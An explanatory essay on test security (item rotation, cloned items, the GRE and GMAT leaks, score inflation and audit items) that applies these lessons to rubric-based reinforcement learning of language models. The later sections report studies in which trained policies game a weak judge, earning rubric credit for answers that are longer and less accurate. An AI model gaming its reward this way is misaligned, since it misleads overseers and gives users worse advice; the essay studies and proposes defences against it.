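Assigning each candidate at random to one of $q$ separate pools caps every item's exposure rate at $1/q$. Barrada, Olea and Abad (2008), in *Rotating Item Banks versus Restriction of Maximum Exposure Rates*, tested whether this works better than setting a stricter cap on the undivided bank. They simulated 20 banks of 2,100 items and a 25-item test with 5,000 candidates. They divided each bank into between two and seven pools. With seven, each pool had 300 items, the recommended minimum for a test of that length. They also varied whether items that discriminate better between candidates tended to be harder, and whether the candidates' abilities matched the difficulty of the bank.

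Tighter exposure control usually reduces accuracy, so a fair comparison has to hold one of the two constant. Nobody can tell in advance which Sympson–Hetter ceiling will produce a given overlap between candidates' tests, so Barrada, Olea and Abad ran the undivided bank under a range of ceilings, starting from the lowest possible, 1.2%. This gave them a curve relating overlap to the typical error in the ability estimates, and they could check which side of it the rotating banks fell on.

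Rotation did very slightly better in every condition, giving smaller errors at the same overlap. Seven sub-banks cut the overlap to about a fifth of its uncontrolled level and raised the typical error by 0.02, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of one. Rotation was still slightly better when the sub-banks had their own ceilings. Barrada and colleagues recommend rotation whenever possible, with a ceiling added if needed. They also see practical advantages. For example, the computer has fewer items to search, and a thief who copies the live item file gets only one sub-bank. They did not test overlapping pools.

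The overlap figure also shows how much the protection depends on random assignment. Two candidates have a one-in-seven chance of getting the same sub-bank, and otherwise they have no items in common. Since the average overlap is a fifth of the original, candidates who get the same sub-bank must share about 7/5, or 1.4, times as many items as they would under the undivided bank. If a programme instead gave everybody the same sub-bank for a month and then moved to the next, candidates who talked to each other within the month would share more items than under the undivided bank.

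### Variants from a template

New items are expensive, which a team including Cohen gives as the main reason programmes reuse old ones. Cloning could produce new items more cheaply. An item writer takes a good item and changes the features they think don't affect its difficulty. For example, a question about a car that covers 180 kilometres in three hours might become one about a printer that produces 240 pages in four minutes.

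The difficulty may change anyway. Glas and van der Linden, in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, allow for this with a statistical model that has two levels. Each clone has its own difficulty and discrimination, and these vary around values typical of its family, meaning all the clones of one parent. In a simplified version with difficulty only, clone $i$ of family $f$ has difficulty

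$$b_{if}=\mu_f+\varepsilon_{if},\qquad \varepsilon_{if}\sim N(0,\sigma_f^2),$$

where $\mu_f$ is the family's average difficulty and $\sigma_f$ shows how far its members differ. A perfect template would have $\sigma_f=0$.

Suppose $\sigma_f$ is 0.5 and a candidate's ability equals the family's average difficulty. With a discrimination of 1, the candidate has a 62% chance of correctly answering a clone that is half a unit easier than average and a 38% chance for one that is half a unit harder. Scoring all clones as equally difficult would therefore be unfair on any single question. Over 25 questions from different families, these differences largely cancel out, and the extra error in the ability estimate is about $0.5/\sqrt{25}$, or 0.1. But if a template makes every clone half a unit easier than its parent, averaging doesn't help, and every candidate's estimate rises by about half a unit,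 however long the test is.

The model also lets a programme use a clone that nobody has answered yet, because the family's average and spread indicate how difficult it is likely to be. However, measurement is less precise. In the example, a clone of unknown difficulty gives about a tenth less information about a well-matched candidate than an item of known difficulty. *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation* (Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden, 2011) extended the approach to families that a computer generates from combinations of design rules.

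A programme can measure whether clones are equally hard. Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, used a language model, under human supervision, to write banks of physics problems. The problems in each bank had the same underlying solution but different settings. They used 20 of these banks in three midterm exams for a class of more than 220 students. In 15 of the banks, the variants showed no statistically significant differences in difficulty. Each variant reached only a small part of the class, so the statistical test could have missed moderate differences in those 15. For two of the uneven banks, they found possible causes by examining language models' answers to the problems: ambiguous wording, unstated constraints that were easy to overlook, and arrangements that invited a common reasoning error.

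### How much a new surface protects

Even clones of equal difficulty protect a test only if knowing one doesn't help with the others. Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless (2004) tested this with 406 undergraduates in *Transfer Between Variants of Quantitative Items*. All the students took the same final test of 27 questions based on retired GRE items, in three sets of nine. Beforehand, each student took one of six practice tests, which contained one related question for every question on the final test. The related question could be a close variant, with new names and numbers but the same mathematics, or a look-alike, with a similar appearance but different mathematics. It could also be a matched item, which shared only the topic, format and approximate difficulty and served as the baseline.

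| Students had previously seen | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A close variant | 6.73 | 6.19 | 5.65 |
| A matched item | 6.92 | 5.72 | 5.23 |
| A look-alike | 6.32 | 5.04 | 4.83 |

The figures are the average number of correct answers out of nine, adjusted for ability. In sets B and C, a close variant raised scores by nearly half a question over the baseline, or about five percentage points, while set A showed no gain. Look-alikes lowered scores in all three sets, though in set C the difference just missed statistical significance. Students had apparently recognised how a question looked and applied the wrong method. Showing them worked explanations of their mistakes between the two tests made no significant difference.

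These students saw each variant once and had little reason to memorise it. Chen, West and Zilles (2018), in *How Much Randomization is Needed to Deter Collaborative Cheating on Asynchronous Exams?*, studied 425 students on an engineering course who had a much stronger motive. The students chose when to take each exam over several days, so early candidates could tip off later ones. Some exam problems also appeared in the homework system, which produced unlimited versions with new numbers. Chen, West and Zilles looked for students who, once the exam had opened, practised its problems far more than chance would explain, and classified an average of 5.5% of students as tipped off.

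When every student got the same problem with different numbers, the tipped-off students gained about 13 percentage points, after adjusting for their slightly weaker performance on problems that nobody could practise. When the computer instead chose each student's problem from a pool of two different problems, the gain fell to about 3 points. With a pool of four, it was about 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The tipped-off students still practised more of the problems in the larger pools than their classmates did (an extra 17% in pools of four), but this hardly improved their scores.

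The study was observational, and the problems in pools of two were easy, which left less room for a gain. The difference between 13 points and 2 is still large. Changing the numbers in a problem makes a memorised answer useless, but a student who has practised the method can still apply it. A different problem requires a different method, and students can prepare only a limited number. Hiding part of an item appears to help little. An experiment that Wollack co-authored gave participants study guides before a test, and a format that doesn't necessarily show all the answer options had only a slight advantage over ordinary multiple choice.

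Some of this transfer is legitimate. Somebody who learns from one clone to recognise a rate problem has learned mathematics. Morley and colleagues worry about rules that work only within one family, such as adding the two numbers whenever a question mentions jelly beans. They suggest pairing each template with a second that produces look-alikes, so that such rules fail. They report that existing policies limit how many variants a parent item may have and how many may appear in one pool. A reworded rubric criterion is much like a clone. If the model being trained earns a point for advice that merely implies a risk, a new phrasing of the same requirement may well reward the same trick.

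### Putting new items on the old scale

A testing programme can pretest a new item by including it unscored in a live test. The programme then calibrates the item, using the answers to estimate its difficulty and discrimination. Sharpnack, Hao and colleagues (2024) write in *BanditCAT and AutoIRT* that calibration takes hundreds of responses per item unless the programme can also use the item's features, as the Duolingo system does. They note that programmes also recalibrate existing items when the candidates, the user interface or the available preparation materials change.

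Testing programmes can postpone calibrating items until after the test because candidates can wait for their scores. *Conditional statistical inference with multistage testing designs* describes this option for tests that adapt in blocks of questions, where content specialists can arrange the items beforehand. In reinforcement learning, however, the reward for a response goes into the next update, so a faulty criterion has already changed the policy by the time anybody examines the results.

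Calibration deals with single items. Equating makes scores on whole test forms comparable, and the simplest design gives two forms to randomly chosen groups from the same population. Angoff and Cowell (1985), in *An Examination of the Assumption That the Equating of Parallel Forms Is Population-Independent*, had about 13,500 candidates for each of two forms of the GRE quantitative test. With groups of that size, a difference in average scores almost certainly comes from the forms. A linear conversion turns a score $x$ on the new form into the score on the old form that lies equally many standard deviations from the mean:

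$$y=\mu_{\text{old}}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,(x-\mu_{\text{new}}).$$

If the old form has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 8, and the new one a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 6, then a score of 33 on the new form corresponds to 38 on the old. Angoff and Cowell also used equipercentile conversion, which matches scores with the same percentile rank and so does not assume a linear relationship between the two forms' scores.

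When the groups are not random samples, the two forms need some items in common to show whether one group is more able than the other. Leaks are especially harmful here, because a new group that has seen the common items in advance looks more able than it is. Its ordinary performance on the fresh items then makes those items look harder than they are, and the conversion compensates by raising everyone's scores, even those of candidates who never saw a leaked question. In simulations, Cohen's team found that preknowledge had a large effect on equated scores, and that the effect grew with the number of leaked items and of candidates who knew them. A programme therefore needs items that are still secure to introduce their replacements.

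Equating adjusts for difficulty, but it cannot make two tests measure the same thing. An equating formula could convert vocabulary scores into mathematics scores with the right mean and spread, but the converted scores would still rank candidates in the wrong order. One sign of this mismatch would be a conversion that changed with the population, so that people who read widely and avoid mathematics needed a different formula from engineers. The title of Angoff and Cowell's report refers to the assumption that conversions between parallel forms do not change in this way.

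For rubrics, this matters more than difficulty does. GRPO scores responses only relative to their group, so halving every reward or lowering each by 0.2 would leave the advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator. A change in the order or relative spacing of the rewards does affect training. Suppose a developer replaces the essential ibuprofen criterion, that the response states the risk, with "warns the user to be careful about this combination". The judge could fairly credit response D, which sends the user to a pharmacist without naming any risk. D's advantage would rise just as it did after the judge's wrong verdict, but the judge would have made no mistake, because the new criterion does not require the response to state the risk.

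Premise 3 therefore needs evidence that the new criteria favour the same answers as the old ones, at least where the old ones were right. A similar average reward does not show this. A developer could score the same responses with both rubrics, then ask pharmacists or a stronger judge which response is better in each pair that the rubrics rank differently. Some of the responses should come from the current policy, since those from earlier policies may not contain the pattern that a new criterion wrongly rewards.

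## Leaked items and predictable items

A replacement item may target the right skill and still fail to protect a test, because candidates may be able to answer it without having the skill. Some candidates know particular items because earlier candidates passed them on. Others have never seen an item from the test but know what its questions are usually like, and have practised for those questions at the expense of everything else. Replacing a leaked item can remove the advantage of having seen it, but replacing a predictable item achieves little if the new one follows the same pattern.

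### Kaplan and the computer-based GRE

In 1994 the American test-preparation company Kaplan set out to show that the computer version of the GRE was insecure. It sent 22 people to nine cities to take the exam and memorise as many questions as possible (The Christian Science Monitor, *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams*). Some questions came up so often that Kaplan could reconstruct much of the test. The work took only a few weeks (Los Angeles Times, *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged*, 1994).

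Kaplan showed the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, parts of 200 questions that Kaplan's test takers had memorised, according to *ETS and Test Cheating* by FairTest, an advocacy group critical of ETS. ETS worried that so few people had collected so many questions, and that their tests had overlapped so much. It suspended computer testing until 3 January 1995, although it had no evidence that any student had used the method to cheat, according to Deseret News' *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found* (1994).

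The simulated adaptive test drew 20 items from a bank of 360, so the average exposure rate was 5.6%. If the test used all its items equally often, 22 people with perfect memories would together remember $1-(1-0.056)^{22}$, or about 72%, of the bank. If each remembered only half of the questions, they would still collect about 46%. If the test used some items more than others, they would collect fewer different items, but mostly the ones the next candidate is most likely to get.

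In The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995), a critic of the test said that anyone who took it twice in six months would know half the questions. ETS replied that the pools were too large for students to cheat by memorising, but it promised more pools, hundreds of additional questions and more scrambling of the order. Kaplan's exercise had shown that a small team could collect live questions, but not how much those questions would raise a later candidate's score.

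ETS also sued Kaplan for copying its questions. Kaplan settled in January 1998, agreeing to pay $150,000 and not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*). In a legal case from about that time, ETS put the cost of one good item at about $1,000 (cited in Wang, 2016, *Detecting Candidate Preknowledge of Items Using A Predictive Checking Method*). At that price, replacing 200 questions would cost about $200,000, more than the settlement. Retiring every item after a few weeks would have protected the GRE from Kaplan's method, but ETS would have had to pay for a new bank each time.

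### Live questions on the web

Eight years later, ETS found a real and much larger leak. Websites in Chinese and Korean were offering questions that earlier candidates had memorised from live versions of the computer-based GRE. On 6 August 2002, ETS announced that it would suspend the computer test in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea from 1 October and bring back a paper test, with sittings in November 2002 and March 2003. The Chinese education network CERNET (2002) reprinted the announcement. The change affected about 55,000 candidates a year.

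According to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002), average GRE scores had risen by 100 points in China and 50 in South Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800. ETS compared 40 countries and found a significant rise only in the affected places (CBS News, 2002). Only the verbal part of the exam showed a sharp increase (Government Technology, 2002). Many verbal questions at the time depended on the meaning of a single word, so answers were easy to memorise and pass on.

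ETS did not know how many people had cheated, but the size of the rise gives some idea. If a share $s$ of candidates used leaked answers and gained $g$ points each on average, the national average would rise by $s\times g$. A rise of 100 points could mean that half of the candidates gained 200 points each. If one in five had cheated, each would have needed to gain 500 points on a scale that spans 600. A Beijing graduate quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Students angry at US test changes* said the percentage of cheats was "not especially big". That is hard to reconcile with the rise in China unless something besides the leaks also raised scores. The comparison across countries does not rule this out, because preparation courses in the region could have improved without affecting scores elsewhere. The main evidence for a leak is that ETS found its own questions online.

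The paper test repeated no questions, so candidates who had memorised the websites' answers gained nothing from them. To do this, ETS had to give up continuous testing and offer the exam on only two dates. Each sitting took place on a single day, so early candidates had no time to help later ones.

The third well-known case concerns ScoreTop, a website that sold access to live questions from the GMAT, the admissions test for business schools. The site closed in June 2008 after a court awarded $2.3 million in damages, plus costs, to the Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC), which owns the test. *Graduate Management Admission Council Completes Investigation of GMAT Test Takers Who Used* (2008) reports that the council cancelled the scores of 84 people that September. Twelve had posted live questions, and the council barred them for at least three years. The other 72 had written on the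 site that they recognised questions from it during their exam, and they were free to retake the test.

The GMAC later examined the tests of all the site's subscribers and concluded that most had gained little or nothing, because the collections contained very few live questions. It also found that the site's owner had written many of the glowing testimonials. The council has an interest in saying that cheating doesn't work, but its explanation is plausible, since a stolen collection helps only to the extent that it covers the next candidate's test.

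Much of an item bank can leak quickly when a programme rarely changes its questions. *Test Coaching on Assessments of Cognitive Constructs* (Do, 2010) describes a 2004 study of websites that collect questions from computing certification exams. The collected questions were surprisingly accurate, and most of the item bank was available after about eight months.

### How much stolen items raise scores

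McLeod, Lewis and Thissen proposed a simple model of preknowledge in 2003. Let $P$ be the probability that a candidate would answer an item correctly without help, and $m$ the probability that the candidate knows the item in advance. The overall probability of a correct answer is then

$$P^*=m+(1-m)P,$$

and preknowledge adds $m(1-P)$. Suppose that $m$ is one half. A candidate who would have had a 30% chance of answering correctly now has a 65% chance, while a candidate who would have had a 90% chance now has 95%. The weaker candidate gains 35 percentage points and the stronger one only 5, so a leaked item also separates the two less sharply than before.

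*Investigating Consequences of Using Item Pre-knowledge in Computerized Multistage Testing* (Sarı, 2019) used this model to simulate a three-block adaptive test. Everyone takes a first block of medium difficulty, and the computer then chooses an easy, medium or hard block at each of the next two stages. The bank had 450 items. Sarı simulated groups of 30 cheaters and repeated each condition 100 times. In one scenario, the cheaters knew every item in their second block, which made up a third of the test.

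| Test length | Average error in estimated ability, no items known | Average error, second block known | Share sent to the hard final block, no items known | Share sent to the hard final block, second block known |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 items | +0.08 | +0.59 | 42% | 52% |
| 60 items | +0.04 | +0.70 | 43% | 57% |

The scale has a standard deviation of one, so an error of 0.59 would make an average candidate look better than about 72% of honest ones. Lengthening the test from 30 to 60 items made honest scores more precise by averaging out luck, but it did not help against the leak because the cheaters still knew a third of the items. In a milder scenario, cheaters could know items in the second and third blocks and were more likely to know the difficult ones. The average error on the 30-item test was then 0.22.

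The correlation between estimated and true ability hardly changed, falling from 0.98 to 0.96 on the shorter test when the cheaters knew the second block. It stayed high because everyone in the simulation cheated, so the leak raised all their scores by similar amounts and left their order much the same. If honest candidates had also taken the test, the cheaters would have outscored many people more able than themselves.

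How much of the item pool has leaked also matters. Stocking, Ward and Potenza (1998), as described by Do, ran a simulation in which every test taker answered every disclosed item correctly. The effect on scores was rather small when 10% of the pool had leaked, but large enough to matter in practice at 20%. In *Conspiracy Theory*, Chuah (2005) simulated thieves who passed on the items they remembered, and found that a small number of thieves could significantly inflate the scores of weaker candidates. The result was nearly the same whether the thieves remembered some kinds of item better than others, as real people had in an earlier part of the study, or were equally likely to steal any item.

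Real informants are less reliable than simulated ones because they forget details and may pass on wrong answers, which can lower a score. But in Do's experiment with tests like those employers use, casual sharing raised scores by a small to moderate amount compared with a control group.

### Scores that did not carry over

In Do's account, item sharing is an extreme form of coaching, which usually means intensive practice on sample questions. The two can look alike because both raise test scores more than they raise the skill being tested, which educational researchers call score inflation. Coaching can inflate scores without anyone stealing a question or breaking a rule.

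Suppose a mathematics course covers 20 equally important topics, and the state test always asks about the same eight. A school moves lessons from the other 12 topics to these eight. The test score rises by ten points, but results on the untested topics fall by five, so average performance across the course rises by only $(8\times10-12\times5)/20$, or one point. Pupils have learned more about the eight topics, and their score is misleading only because people read it as a measure of the whole course.

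*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) presents the best-known evidence, which comes from a large American school district. The district's third-grade pupils had been doing well on one commercial mathematics test. When the district switched to a competing test, the average fell by about half a school year, then climbed back to roughly the old level over the next four years. Koretz and colleagues then gave the old test to a sample of classes, and the pupils scored about half a school year lower on it than pupils had before the change.

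The initial fall may only mean that the new test was harder. But the later gains on the new test came with losses on the old one, which suggests that teachers had adapted their lessons to whichever test was in use. If pupils had recovered by learning more mathematics, they should have done at least as well on the old test as earlier pupils had. The study cannot show how much of this was general coaching. Some teachers may also have remembered particular questions, because school districts at the time often gave the same version of a commercial test for several years.

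From 1992, Kentucky rewarded or penalised schools according to their results on a new state test. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) compared those results with the state's scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that samples pupils and has no consequences for their schools. Fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, while scores on the national test did not rise. Mathematics scores rose on both tests between 1992 and 1996, but roughly four times as much on the state test.

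Pupils may try less hard on a test that doesn't count, but this would lower their national scores in every year, so it could not explain why the two tests showed such different changes over time. A difference in content is also hard to blame, because Kentucky had designed its test partly to reflect the national one. The mathematics results also show that inflation and learning can occur together, since Kentucky's pupils did improve, but by about a quarter as much as the state's scores suggested.

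### New questions with an old pattern

A test can be predictable even if the state writes new questions every year. In *The Roots of Score Inflation* (2013), Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz examined mathematics tests in New York and Massachusetts for patterns that would make coaching easier. They found that the tests emphasised some parts of the curriculum and seldom or never covered others, and that questions on a topic often took a similar form from year to year. Teachers could find these patterns by reading old tests that the states had published.

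For example, a test might use a different right triangle every year, but always one whose sides are in the ratio 3:4:5 or 5:12:13. Published triangles are never reused, so memorising their answers doesn't help. But a pupil who has memorised the two ratios can find the missing side each year without knowing Pythagoras' theorem, and will get stuck only when a triangle has sides of, say, 4 and 7.

Exposure control cannot detect this problem because it tracks how often each item appears, not how often a pattern does. If the bank of 360 items is used evenly and one item in ten follows the same pattern, each item appears on only 5.6% of 20-item tests, but almost nine in ten tests contain at least one item with the pattern. Replacing all 36 patterned items with new ones of the same kind resets their exposure to zero but doesn't change how often the pattern appears.

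A comparison that works well for detecting leaks can also mislead when items are predictable. Wang, for instance, estimates a candidate's ability from items that few people have seen, then checks whether the candidate does suspiciously well on items that many have seen. This can catch a candidate with stolen answers, who does better on the old items, but it misses a pupil who relies on the two ratios, because that pupil does equally well on old and new triangles.

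### Audit items

Koretz and Béguin proposed a way to detect this kind of inflation in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (2010). A state would include audit items in its ordinary test. These measure the same content as the regular items but avoid the features that make the regular items predictable. For the right triangle, the audit item might use sides of 4 and 7 or present the problem without a diagram. Pupils who have learned the theorem should improve on both kinds of item, while those who have learned only the two ratios will improve mainly on the regular ones.

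Write $\Delta_R$ for the gain on regular items and $\Delta_A$ for the gain on audit items over the same period. With suitable scaling, an estimate of the inflation is

$$\Delta_R-\Delta_A.$$

Suppose the share of correct answers rises from 60% to 72% on regular items and from 50% to 53% on audit items. The gains are 12 and 3 points, so about 9 points of the improvement did not carry over. Unfamiliar questions may be harder even for pupils who have had no coaching, so the initial 10-point gap is not evidence of inflation. A state therefore needs to compare results over time, or between groups with different amounts of coaching.

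Putting both kinds of item in one test has advantages over the separate test that Koretz and Barron used. Pupils answer both kinds on the same day and have the same reasons to try hard, and the state gets results for every school that takes the test. The state can also give different audit items to different pupils, which covers more content without making anybody's test much longer. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports that trials in New York's 2011 and 2012 mathematics tests found many instances of apparent inflation.

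Audit items expose only the patterns that their writers have noticed. If audit and regular items share a feature that nobody thought to vary, coaching for it raises scores on both, and the estimated inflation stays at zero. Audit items also become predictable if they keep departing from the regular format in the same way, because teachers can prepare pupils for that. A state that published a few odd triangles each year would have to keep changing what made them odd.

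### What replacement removes

Premise 4 is that lessons about one item or criterion do not help on the others. This is nearly true of leaked answers. A candidate who had memorised the GRE websites had no advantage on a paper test with entirely new questions. But the replacement has to be different enough. The tipped-off engineering students still gained when only the numbers changed, because they had practised the method.

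For predictable tests, the premise is often false. The American district broke the pattern by adopting a different test, and scores fell at once. They rose again as teachers adapted, so even a successful change gave only temporary protection. If the district had alternated between the two tests every year, teachers would have had a reason to prepare pupils for both. This might have been an improvement, since skills that help on two tests are more likely to be general than skills that help on one, but it would not have discouraged shortcuts that worked on both.

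### Which kind of problem training has

A policy normally receives the prompt but not the rubric, so it has no equivalent of the questions on ScoreTop. It also learns much less from each attempt than a candidate does from an informant. In the ibuprofen example, response A earned 0.15 more than response B because it named another painkiller, but the reward does not show which criterion made the difference. Training reinforces A as a whole, so only repeated comparisons can separate the feature that earned the points from features that happened to accompany it.

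Training favours features that earn points on many prompts. A run of 1,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step drawn from a set of 40,000, visits each prompt 1.6 times on average, which leaves little opportunity to reinforce a trick that works on only one. If a fifth of the rubrics contain the criterion "well-organized", the same run applies it about 12,800 times. A bulleted summary that satisfies the judge will earn points most of those times, whatever the topic. The policy can acquire this habit without access to the criterion's wording, just as a pupil can learn to expect certain triangles without seeing the next test.

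Reward hacking therefore usually resembles coaching more than theft, but it differs from coaching in two ways. Teachers can deliberately look for patterns in old tests, while a policy can learn only from the responses it produces. If it never produces a bulleted summary, no reward can reinforce one, and this keeps it from learning some shortcuts, at least for a while. A teacher may also decline to use a shortcut that leaves pupils ignorant, while the update rule reinforces anything that raises the score.

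Training can also resemble theft. If a developer trains for many passes on a few hundred prompts, the policy can learn, for each prompt, an answer that the judge wrongly accepts. If the developer puts the rubric in the prompt, the policy could tailor its response to the exact wording. In both cases, new prompts or criteria should remove much of the advantage. If the policy has instead learned a general habit, the developer has to check whether the new criteria still reward it.

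A reworded ibuprofen criterion, for example, might still credit a response that only hints at the risk by sending the user to a pharmacist. A criterion that deducts points for mentioning a danger without saying what it is would counter this, provided the judge applies it correctly. Whether the judge does so depends on how much its errors carry over from one criterion to another.

Developers could borrow audit items from testing as well as rotation. For each prompt, they would write extra criteria that measure the same quality in an unfamiliar way, keep them out of the reward, and periodically score the same responses on them. If the score on the training criteria rose from 0.60 to 0.80 while the score on the audit criteria rose only from 0.55 to 0.58, much of the gain would be specific to the training criteria. But if the same judge scored both sets, an error that affected every criterion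 would raise both scores. A stronger judge can expose that error, as in Yang and colleagues' comparison of proxy and gold scores, but if it uses the training rubric, it will still miss an invented dosage that no criterion mentions. Developers need a different judge to apply the audit criteria if they want to catch both problems.

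## What happens when a model trains against a fixed rubric

In ordinary rubric training, each prompt keeps the same criteria and judge throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies this way with a weak judge and with a strong one, and checked which of the gains a panel of better judges accepted.

### A weak judge and a strong one

The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Some runs used 12,519 medical prompts and others used 19,806 scientific ones. Each prompt had its own rubric. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini judged one run and GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but much more expensive, judged another. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and its verdicts never counted toward the reward.

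Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts that it had not trained on. Mahmoud and colleagues then calculated the exploitation rate, the share of newly earned credit that the policy did not deserve. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With weights $w_k$, and summing over the criteria of all the test prompts,

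$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

Suppose that at one checkpoint the judge credits the response to the ibuprofen prompt only for naming another painkiller. At the next checkpoint, the judge also credits the response for stating the risk (weight 1.0) and for sending the user to a pharmacist (0.7), but the whole panel finds that it never states the risk. The painkiller criterion doesn't count because the judge had already credited it, so the new credit totals 1.7. Of that, 1.0 is wrong, which makes the exploitation rate for this prompt 59%.

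| Subject and training judge | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit, before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---:|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. With the weak judge in medicine, versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

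In the medical run with the weak judge, the policy still improved for about the first half of training, then got slightly worse on two measures. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training judge's score kept rising. The score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell back to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (Mahmoud and colleagues put it at a quarter). With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

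The HealthBench result matters because the exploitation rate can rise even if the policy is no better at exploiting the judge. Responses vary randomly, so some newly credited criteria are borderline cases that received credit by chance. As real improvements run out, these cases make up more of the new credit, which can raise the rate.

The panel is also an imperfect reference. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with pass-or-fail labels from medical and scientific experts, on a 100-point measure that weights both verdicts equally. The panel's unanimous rejections and the strong training judge both scored about 80, and the weak judge scored about 75. Some of the credits that the strong judge gave and the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. The difference between the two training judges is more reliable, although each setting had only one training run.

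### Three ways to credit a criterion wrongly

Across the four main runs, the training judges gave 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. A language model described the reason for each in one sentence, and a second model sorted the descriptions into three types.

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the response supplied only some of them. A judge might credit "names the risk and explains its cause" when the response only names the risk.
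- In 34.6%, the judge treated something implied or missing as if the response had stated it. The wrong verdict on response D is of this type.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted something on the right topic that did not match the criterion, such as a warning about stomach bleeding where the criterion asks about blood pressure.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each type's share of the errors was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. The policy apparently learned to write more of the kinds of responses that the judge had misjudged from the start. However, the types are broad, so the policy could have developed new habits within a type without changing that type's share.

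### The self-internalisation gap

Getting three verdicts from leading models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalisation gap. For each of 300 prompts, the policy writes ten responses with the rubric in its instructions. They then calculate the probability the policy assigns to those responses with and without the rubric.

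Write $\ell(y\mid x,C)$ for the average log-probability per token of response $y$ when the policy is given both the prompt $x$ and the rubric $C$, and $\ell(y\mid x)$ for the same average when it is given only the prompt. The gap is the average of

$$\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C).$$

The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the responses with the rubric's help. If the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.4. A later gap of −0.2 would mean that what the policy writes without the rubric had become more like what it writes with the rubric.

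In all four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). Two curves that climb and then level off will correlate strongly almost regardless of the cause, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The peaks were within 100 steps of each other in every run. The training judge's score peaked at or near the final checkpoint, so with the weak judge it did not show that improvement had stopped.

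Given the medical rubrics as instructions, the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the best score that training with the weak judge achieved without those instructions. The policy could already meet many of the rubrics' criteria once it was given them. The gap measures quality using responses written to the rubric as the ideal, so it cannot detect a fault that the rubric does not cover.

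### A higher rubric score and a worse answer

To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. When the panel's three models judged with the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Without the rubric, they gave these average ratings from 1 to 7:

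| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' total weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear layout, while only 8.6% depended on the absence of errors or other unwanted content. A rubric's author can list the facts that a good answer contains, but not every false or irrelevant statement that a bad one might add. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, and it contained more factual claims and more false ones.

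This evidence is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics. They also told the rubric-free judges to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which probably increased the preference for the untrained model. Still, the trained policy's lower rating for factual correctness is hard to attribute to taste.

A stronger judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. The overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 points after training with the strong one. HealthBench scores rose steadily during the strong-judge run, but HealthBench also grades answers against rubrics, so the same faults can go undetected.

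### Criteria that make up for one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in which the same judge measured both the gain and the loss. The experimenters trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical prompts for 300 steps. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the trained models on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The coverage score uses criteria that are specific to each conversation and resemble the training rubrics. The appropriateness score uses criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

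For the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three training runs. The same judge scored both sets, so a change of judge cannot explain the difference. The trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters in response to a prompt that said only "My baby has a fever". It failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

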